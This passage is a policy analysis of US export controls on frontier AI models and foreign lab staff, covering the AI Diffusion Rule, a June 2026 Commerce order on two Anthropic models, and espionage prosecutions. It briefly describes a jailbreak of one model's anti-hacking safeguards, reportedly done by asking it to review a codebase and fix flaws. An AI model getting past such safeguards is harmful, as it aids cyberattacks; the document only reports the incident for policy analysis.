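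Controls on weights or models would affect far more people. The Commerce Department can add an item to its control list, or it can write to a single company and require a license. It used the second method in June 2026, when it cut foreign persons off from two Anthropic models.

The consequences also depend on how much of a lab's work a measure covers. Either of the two hypothetical labs described earlier could probably staff a 40-person classified project with citizens, unless the project needed a particular specialist who was not one. Classifying the entire training program would exclude every non-citizen. If an EAR control on the weights applied to every country and exempted no one, the first lab would need up to 150 individual licenses and the second up to 400.

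### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has written one general export control on model weights. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 10^26 mathematical operations during training.

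According to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the control did not apply to a model that took less computing than it would take to match the best openly published model. The threshold could therefore have risen as open models improved, which would have left more closed models outside the rule.

For models above the threshold, exporting the weights to any country required a license. BIS would by default deny licenses for companies headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and 17 other partners, such as Britain, Japan and Canada.

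The rule nevertheless exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the listed places. Because the United States was on the list, a PRC national with a permanent job at OpenAI could have worked with OpenAI's weights in San Francisco without a license, but would have needed one to do the same job for the San Francisco office of a Beijing company. An intern or short-term visitor at OpenAI would probably not have qualified for the exemption.

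The exemption applied only to access inside the lab. An employee who copied the weights to a server in Shanghai would still have made an unlicensed export. BIS had concluded that the weights were sensitive enough for a worldwide license requirement, yet it let the labs decide which of their own permanent staff could use them. That is evidence of what a workable control might look like, although it does not prove that the arrangement would have been secure.

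The exemption was never really tested. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) and found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not formally withdrawn it. The law firm Pillsbury warned companies that they could face some risk over past exports, since the government has five years to bring a case.

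The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to have formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a new rule that took effect on November 19, which restored earlier license requirements for advanced chips and added to them. The BIS announcement (2026) also discusses chips and servers and does not mention model weights.

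A full repeal would have removed both the control on weights and its exemption for employees. In that case, no general license requirement for weights is now in force, so foreign staff need no license to work with them unless another control applies. A future control would not automatically restore the exemption. If BIS listed weights again without it, the ordinary deemed-export rules would apply, and each foreign person covered by the control would need a license or an exception.

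### Model outputs as controlled technology

Even without a control on weights, a lab could break export law through what its models write. An article in Just Security argues that a frontier model's output can be controlled technology under the EAR or technical data under ITAR, depending on the particular exchange.

Their reasoning starts from the way both regimes control information, which is by what it enables someone to do, whatever form it takes. If an engineer's instructions for improving a missile's guidance system are technical data, the same instructions should also be controlled when a model writes them. When a foreign employee in California reads them on a screen, the lab may have released technical data to a foreign person, even if no one at the company already knew the information.

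This argument has limits. Public information is generally outside both regimes, so a model that repeats a published paper has probably released nothing controlled. ITAR also excludes general engineering principles. To be controlled, information must also be "required" for a controlled item, and a vague or incorrect answer may not meet that test. The risk is remote for someone who uses a model to fix bugs in a web application.

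The risk of an export violation is much greater in the weapons and cyberattack tests that labs run before a release, because a successful test could produce the information that the regulations control. Nobody can tell beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR, where a PRC national might get a license, or under ITAR, where the policy is denial. A license application must also describe the technology, which is difficult when it does not exist yet. These difficulties explain why Just Security accepts barring some Chinese nationals from such tests, though not from the models altogether.

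A broader theory treats the model itself as controlled technology because of what it could produce. It would affect everyone with access, including a designer who only asks the model to suggest colors. The June order relied on this theory, which the law firm Mayer Brown considers new. The firm notes that the statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Under either definition, the government would presumably have to identify the item for which the model is necessary, which the order did not do.

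The theory also conflicts with BIS's earlier position on remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. An employee who types questions into a model never receives the weights, so under the older view only the answers could be a deemed export, and most would not be. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubted BIS already had it. BIS's November 2026 rule regulates remote access to advanced chips in data centers that serve companies based in China and other restricted countries, not what a lab's own staff may ask a model.

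Just Security has urged the government to publish a clear framework for when foreign staff need a license, so that labs do not have to infer the rules from letters to individual companies. For now, a cautious lab has good reason to treat weapons tests as potentially controlled, but much less reason to treat every conversation with a model that way.

### Access by legal status

The table shows how each regime applies to someone who needs the information for work in the United States, assuming no contract adds further limits. The last column covers a permanent employee of a US lab under the Diffusion Rule before its repeal.

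| Status | Classified information | ITAR technical data | EAR-controlled technology | Weights under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | Eligible after investigation | No license | No license | No license |
| Naturalized citizen | Eligible after investigation, which weighs any foreign ties | No license | No license | No license |
| Green-card holder | No clearance; rare LAA, of little use to PRC nationals | No license | No license | No license |
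| Refugee or asylee | No clearance; rare LAA, of little use to PRC nationals | No license | No license | No license |
| Temporary visa, British citizen only | No clearance; rare LAA | License or exemption | License if the technology needs one for Britain | No license |
| Temporary visa, Canadian citizen who used to be Chinese | No clearance; rare LAA | Policy of denial | License if the technology needs one for Canada | No license |
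| Temporary visa, PRC national | No clearance; LAA of little use | Policy of denial | License if the technology needs one for China; no access while the application is pending | No license |

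## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of June 12, 2026 is the only known case of the US government applying a nationality rule to a frontier lab's models. The rule lasted 18 days, and the department partly exempted the lab's foreign staff after 14. It is an imperfect test of such rules because officials were responding to a flaw in a product sold to the public, and none of the reasons they gave concerned anything a foreign employee had done.

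### How a jailbreak led to a nationality rule

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group of customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release without protection.

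*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

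Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's foreign customers. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

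Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. An administration official gave a more practical reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own defenses before such a model was widely available. The official also said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

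Anthropic disputed both the danger and the government's response to it. In its public statement, the company said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that the US government, a British government institute, private organizations and its own teams had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release, which is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios.

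More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Their support strengthens Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor, but the government never published the evidence that alarmed it.

The jailbreak had little to do with nationality, whichever side was right about it. Anyone with an account could have tried it, including an American criminal. An executive order earlier that month had set up voluntary testing of advanced models and deliberately avoided a licensing system. The administration seems to have used a nationality rule because export law let it act by letter on the same day. An export control could restrict only transfers abroad or to foreign persons. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because of how export law defines a transfer.

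### Sorting customers and sorting staff

The letter required a license before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Under the letter's terms, American customers in the United States could have kept their access, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not tell which customers were American.

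The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why. Someone who opens an account supplies an email address and fills in a form that does not ask about nationality. The company can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but a cheap commercial service can disguise that location, and a foreign national may be in the United States anyway. Business users are even harder to sort by nationality. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build a model into their own tools, which send it requests automatically, so a foreign contractor could use Fable 5 through sales software without logging in to Anthropic.

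Even with reliable passport checks, nothing in the order would have stopped an American from passing a model's answers to a foreign national.

The shutdown is good evidence that a lab with hundreds of millions of users cannot sort them by nationality in an evening, but much weaker evidence that it cannot sort its employees. A rule that applied only to employees would have been far easier to carry out, regardless of how it affected their work. Anthropic should have been able to use its right-to-work records to identify most of the staff who needed a license. R Street calls compliance "completely impossible", partly because a company cannot use location to block a foreign-born engineer who works in its San Francisco office, but the company can disable that engineer's account.

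### Whether green-card holders needed a license

Anthropic wrote that the order covered "any foreign national", but the letter used the narrower export-law term "foreign person". The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, applies the definition in the export regulations, under which green-card holders did not need a license.

A rumor spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before. IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* that he has a green card and was exempt, but Anthropic would not confirm details about individual employees.

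It is unclear which definition Anthropic applied to its staff on the night of June 12. A company facing criminal penalties with a few hours to act might well have blocked every non-citizen before checking the definitions.

The order was meant to keep the models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but it covered temporary visa holders from every country and did not cover green card holders. Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, would have needed a license at 32, when she was on an H-1B, but not at 35, when she had a green card and was still a Chinese citizen. Her cousin Chen, a Canadian citizen on an H-1B, would also have needed one, as would a British colleague on a temporary visa.

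### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

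The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can require a license when an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the worry about foreign military intelligence well founded, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country.

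The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as an export, since BIS has previously taken the position that using software over the internet does not. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release.

The government could reply that extensive access to a model gives away some of the technology, because users can "distill" the model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The essay responds by pointing to how the EAR treat ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. That comparison is persuasive as a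 reading of the existing rules, although distillation may give a competitor more than reverse engineering usually does.

Experts disagreed about how weak the government's legal position was. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter was public and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He distinguished between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and all access to it, and thought export law fit weights best. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

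The security concern was about customers, who could have used the jailbreak, but the argument that they received an export was weak. Employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive controlled technology if the weights are controlled, as the Harvard Law Review essay concedes. If the government ever wanted to restrict a lab's foreign staff deliberately, a control on weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the June letter did.

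### What happened inside Anthropic

The best reporting from inside the company comes from *The New York Times*, whose journalists saw employees' private chats. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) reproduces a long extract. Managers were told to prepare customers for a possible disruption, but the explanation kept changing. Employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a major vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one engineer wrote. Engineers also asked each other whether the order would damage the company's plan to go public.

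Six days later, Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers and said they were in a holding pattern. Some thought the administration was singling out the company, as it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?" asked one employee quoted in NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, which draws on the same *Times* report.

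None of these quotations identifies the speaker as a foreign national, and they are mostly about the company's future rather than anyone's immigration status. No first-hand account by an employee who needed a license appears to have been published.

The number of employees who lost access is also unknown. Semafor wrote on the night of the order that "many" of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals, but gave no figure. Just Security says that the company stopped its foreign-person employees from using the two models, but public accounts do not make clear whether their American colleagues kept internal access. If the Americans lost it too, the order delayed whole teams. Otherwise, it split teams by immigration status, which is closer to what a permanent nationality rule would do.

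No one has reported which projects stopped. The order named only two models, and older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so foreign researchers could presumably keep working on anything that did not require Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic had new safeguards ready by June 30, so the order did not prevent a fix, though it could have slowed one.

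The episode cannot show whether such a rule would drive researchers away. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Few people change jobs, let alone countries, within 18 days. Even if some Anthropic employees left later in the year, it would be hard to separate the order's effect from the effects of the Pentagon dispute or the company's stock market listing.

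### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's senior technical staff met with officials almost daily after the order. Lutnick made the first concession in a second letter on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign national employees, or to organizations on an approved list and their foreign national employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved institutions at more than 100. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

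The second letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

| Period in 2026 | Foreign-person staff using Mythos 5 | Foreign-person staff using Fable 5 | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to June 26 | License required | License required | Both models off for everyone |
| June 26 to June 30 | No license | License required | Mythos 5 returning to approved organizations; Fable 5 off |
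| After June 30 | No license | No license | Access returning from July 1 |

For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but needed a license for the more restricted public one. This arrangement makes more sense if officials were mainly concerned about the public release of Fable 5 than if they mainly feared leaks by foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but did not describe them, so Anthropic may have agreed to new internal controls on its staff, though nothing public shows that it did.

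The exemption also appears to have covered every nationality. The wording Axios quotes applied to foreign national employees without excluding any country, so a PRC national at Anthropic or at an approved bank could have used Mythos 5. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had similarly let permanent employees of American labs work with controlled weights whatever their citizenship. Two administrations with very different approaches to AI thus put worldwide controls on frontier models but exempted the labs' foreign staff, the first from the outset and the second within two weeks.

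No foreign employee is publicly known to have received an individual license while the controls were in force. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Anthropic would have had to apply through BIS's ordinary online system. The usual limit for handling an application is 90 days, five times as long as the controls lasted.

It is uncertain why officials changed their minds. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new classifiers (programs that detect and block risky requests). As a side effect, some routine coding tasks go to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and more cooperation on jailbreaks. These commitments concern the product and how the company tests it, and none of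 them limits what foreign staff may do.

### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Legion is American, but according to The Next Web (2026), its developers include Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

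Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and let the government argue that there was nothing left to decide. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government could therefore use the same legal theory against another lab, which would have no precedent to rely on.

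### The reported plan to bar foreign employees

The order alarmed other labs partly because officials had reportedly considered something similar before. According to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, as summarized by Just Security, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. They left this out of the June 2 executive order because the industry objected.

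OpenAI seems to have been among the objectors. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relies on The Information, describes a message that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent to staff that weekend. Kwon wrote that the company had argued forcefully to the government that the United States cannot keep its AI lead unless companies are free to recruit top talent from every country. He also wrote that OpenAI did not yet know what the action against Anthropic meant for other companies.

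The account comes from a single news outlet, and no draft of such a rule has become public. It is unclear whether officials meant to cover all foreign nationals or only those from certain countries, and whether they wanted to restrict access to the weights alone or any use of a model. Still, the report matters because it describes a deliberate rule about staff, which the June letter was not. The exemption on June 26 suggests that the officials who negotiated with Anthropic did not want to revive the idea.

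Talks between the government and the labs continued over the summer. Business Recorder's *US in talks with AI companies for voluntary model standards, FT reports*, a Reuters story about a *Financial Times* report, says the two sides were discussing voluntary standards that would clarify who can use advanced models in the United States and abroad. That wording could include a lab's foreign employees as well as its customers, but it does not show that the companies were negotiating to prevent a ban on foreign staff.

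The framework that followed in August creates a voluntary procedure for labs to submit models to the government before release, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*. The administration declined to publish the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions employees. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary. Its best-known commitments concern internal safety teams and outside auditors, and it is unclear whether any of its commitments affects foreign staff.

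About a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told defense, energy and intelligence officials to help protect the most advanced models of any AI company that wanted assistance. Just Security points out that this help includes "assisting with personnel vetting", which would let a lab judge foreign employees individually instead of excluding them as a group.

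## Whether nationality identifies the people likely to steal secrets

The June order affected Anthropic's foreign staff as a result of a dispute over customers. A rule aimed at staff would need a separate justification, on the grounds that nationality helps predict who will hand over a lab's secrets. There are serious reasons to think it does for PRC nationals, but how much is uncertain because no public data show theft rates at frontier labs for any group.

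### The case for a rule about PRC nationals

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the argument a legal basis. Article 7 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help. Scholars disagree about how far the duty extends beyond China's borders, and a Chinese court cannot easily punish someone in San Francisco. But a PRC national who refused a request would have to consider the risk to themselves on their next trip home and to relatives still in China.

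Pressure through those relatives is the most serious part of the case. An honest person may still copy a file if their father has just lost his medical care, and they have good reason to hide the threat from an employer.

China also pays for help. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, considers it "almost certain" that China will keep using economic espionage and foreign talent recruitment. A former CIA officer warned that American firms are competing against "the largest intelligence apparatus in the world" (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). China has repeatedly denied stealing intellectual property.

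A lab can also easily apply a nationality rule using its work-authorization records, but it might never find out which employees Chinese officials have threatened.

These sources of risk depend on nationality to different degrees. The legal duty applies to PRC citizens and should end when someone becomes an American citizen. Pressure works through relatives and property, so it can continue after naturalization. People of any nationality can be recruited with money, including Americans with debts.

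### Gladstone AI's findings

The most detailed public account of this pressure is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over 12 months, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that all US frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A senior researcher at one lab told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers are foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees are Chinese nationals.

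Intelligence professionals said in interviews that Chinese officials usually start with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career. If that fails, the officials may confiscate property, imprison relatives or make them disappear, and intimidate the target in the United States.

Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. A former senior intelligence official said that, in cases that are not public, China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. A former national security executive described a power outage at Berkeley when Chinese students in a dormitory panicked because they could not complete a compulsory check-in. The executive said that if a student missed a check-in, the student's mother might not get her insulin.

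The Berkeley story passed from a dormitory supervisor to counterintelligence staff to the executive before it reached the report. It does not establish how many students had to check in, or whether any of them later worked at an AI lab. The report's personnel chapter identifies no lab researcher whom China coerced. Such cases may well exist without appearing in the report, since intelligence officers cannot discuss live investigations and victims have good reason to stay silent. But nobody can estimate a rate of theft from these interviews.

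Harris and Harris also recommend assuming that China already knows every algorithmic secret the US labs have. That assumption may be prudent for planning, but it does not show that China has obtained any particular method. Senators Grassley and Banks cited an unnamed April 2025 report in their letters to the labs. It appears to be the Harris and Harris report, so the letters do not independently confirm it.

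Several former defense and intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that Chinese intelligence selects targets by ethnicity more than by citizenship, and also presses US citizens who have relatives or money in China. If the officers are right, a rule against PRC nationals would miss some of the people under pressure. A rule based on ethnicity would exclude Americans because of their ancestry, and Harris and Harris do not propose one. They want the government to vet, clear and hire top researchers from abroad, perhaps by greatly expanding the Limited Access Authorization program.

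### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic

The Pentagon raised the nationality of lab staff in its legal fight with Anthropic. It had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic sued. In a March 2026 declaration, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic's PRC employees added to the security risk. Other labs also employ PRC nationals, but Michael argued that those companies' conduct offset the risk.

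If an employer's good conduct can offset the risk, nationality alone does not make a lab unsafe. By Michael's own reasoning, Anthropic differed from its rivals in how far the Pentagon trusted it. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar conclusion about the government's case as a whole in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic. The judge called the government's record "slim" and ruled mostly for the company. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

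The dispute continued after that ruling. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law in September. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as still open in November, after Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

In response to the point about foreign staff, an Anthropic executive named Ramasamy told the court that the company's personnel go through the government's security clearance vetting, according to AIChief. He added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic is the only AI company where cleared staff have developed the models meant for classified settings.

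This answers only part of Michael's concern. PRC nationals cannot get security clearances, so Ramasamy must have been describing other employees. Clearing the people who build the classified models makes sabotage of those models less likely, but it leaves open whether a PRC national elsewhere in the company could steal the methods behind its commercial models. To show a security failure, Michael would have needed evidence about what PRC employees could access, because employing them is not itself a failure.

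### What the prosecutions show

#### Linwei Ding

The clearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. To convict him of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

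Ding copied thousands of pages to a personal account. They covered chip designs and software used to train advanced models, and Ding was secretly working with Chinese companies while he launched his own, Macias reports. His hope of attracting investors suggests a commercial motive, though the Office of Senator Jim Banks also cites the Justice Department's view that Chinese policies promoting AI motivated him. His lawyer told the jury that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

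The US Department of Justice described Ding as a PRC national living in California, which could mean he had either a green card or a visa. A rule barring PRC nationals from chip designs and training software would have stopped him. A rule limited to model weights would not have, and neither would a rule like the June order, which restricted the use of two finished models.

#### The recording device at OpenAI

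Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. In late September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that cameras had filmed Alfozan several times near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Security staff also reportedly found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identification.

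Federal authorities arrested him on October 9, and he pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story. He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations on his computer, many of them about possible trade secrets.

The motive is in dispute. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) describes a filing in which prosecutors wrote that the engineer might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project. They also said the Saudi government had bought one-way tickets home for his wife and child, and that a Saudi military official had rebooked the trip after a cancellation.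 His lawyer replied that the official was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem.

On November 24 the judge granted Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors said their investigation was not complete. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

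If the allegations are true, a rule against PRC nationals would not have stopped Alfozan, who is Saudi. Nor would a rule denying foreign nationals access to weights or models, since hiding a microphone requires no access to a computer system. Only a rule that kept him out of the building would have worked. OpenAI had already barred him from the room, so a better lock or more frequent searches might have helped more than excluding another category of employees.

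#### Other cases

In an indictment of several Silicon Valley engineers, the US Department of Justice alleges that one defendant, Samaneh Ghandali, used her phone to take about 24 photographs of another defendant's work screen the night before the two traveled to Iran in December 2023, and that a device associated with her accessed the pictures there. Photographing a screen would get around many computer controls. The effect of a nationality rule would depend on each defendant's citizenship and immigration status, which a trip to Iran does not establish.

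Citizens also steal secrets. Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking a confidential file before he left for his own startup, which Uber bought. President Trump later pardoned him. His motive was commercial, and an American company would have benefited.

A case at Twitter shows that a foreign government can recruit Americans as well as its own citizens. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes an alleged plot to pass users' private information to Saudi officials. Of the two employees, Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen and Ahmad Abouammo was an American. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, but Alzabarah had already left for Saudi Arabia.

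Chinese intelligence also tries to recruit Americans. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents* accuses two PRC nationals of secretly working for the Chinese government and trying to recruit members of the US military. One of them, Yuance Chen, had a green card, so export law would not have treated him as a foreign person. An employer that excluded every PRC national would still have faced a risk from the people such recruiters approach.

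| Person | Nationality and status | Access | Proven or alleged motive | Would a nationality rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (convicted) | PRC national; green card or visa unclear | Google's AI chip and training software files | His own startup; Chinese AI policy | Yes, if it covered those files |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (pleaded not guilty) | Saudi national; immigration status unclear | The building, but not the conference room | Business, aid to a foreign government, or both | Only if it kept him out of the building |
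| Anthony Levandowski (pleaded guilty, pardoned) | French-American | Google's self-driving car files | His own startup | No |
| Ahmad Abouammo (convicted) | US citizen | Twitter user data | Payment | No |
| Ali Alzabarah (charged) | Saudi citizen | Twitter user data | Helping Saudi officials | Yes, if it covered Saudi nationals and user data |

### Counting known spies

Two collections of espionage cases are broader, though neither concerns AI labs. Katherine Herbig wrote *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center. The study covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2007. Most were born in the United States, but naturalized citizens made up roughly a third of those who began spying after 1990, a larger share than in earlier decades. The later offenders were also more likely to have relatives or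 other close ties abroad.

That share is far higher than naturalized citizens' share of the population, so foreign ties seem to matter. But the study covers only citizens, so it cannot show how often non-citizens spy. It does show that some spying persists under a citizenship rule, since the government has long reserved clearances almost entirely for citizens and many of the 173 held one.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people, including non-citizens, who committed espionage or related crimes on US soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 39.3 percent were native-born, 59.9 percent were foreign-born, and the rest were of unknown origin. Immigrants were about six times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified offenders, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 2.2 million compared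 with 1 in 13.1 million.

This is the best statistical support for the view that foreign birth predicts espionage, but it does not apply easily to a lab. The headline figures combine naturalized citizens with people on visas. They also seem to cover offenses well beyond stealing research, since Mexico is among the five most common foreign countries of birth, alongside China, Iran, Taiwan and Russia. And the rates are for all residents, most of whom have no access to secrets, so part of the gap may arise because immigrants are more likely than natives to work in engineering.

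Both collections include only people whom investigators identified, and investigators do not search every group equally. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program to find and prosecute economic espionage linked to China. Extra scrutiny of people with Chinese ties would produce more cases among them even if they stole secrets at the same rate as everyone else. If investigators caught half of foreign-born offenders but a quarter of native-born ones, an observed ratio of six to one would reflect a true ratio of three to one.

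The figures can also understate the risk from foreign nationals, if foreign governments' best agents are mostly foreign nationals. A trained agent who copies little and never starts a company is harder to catch than an engineer who pitches his startup to investors.

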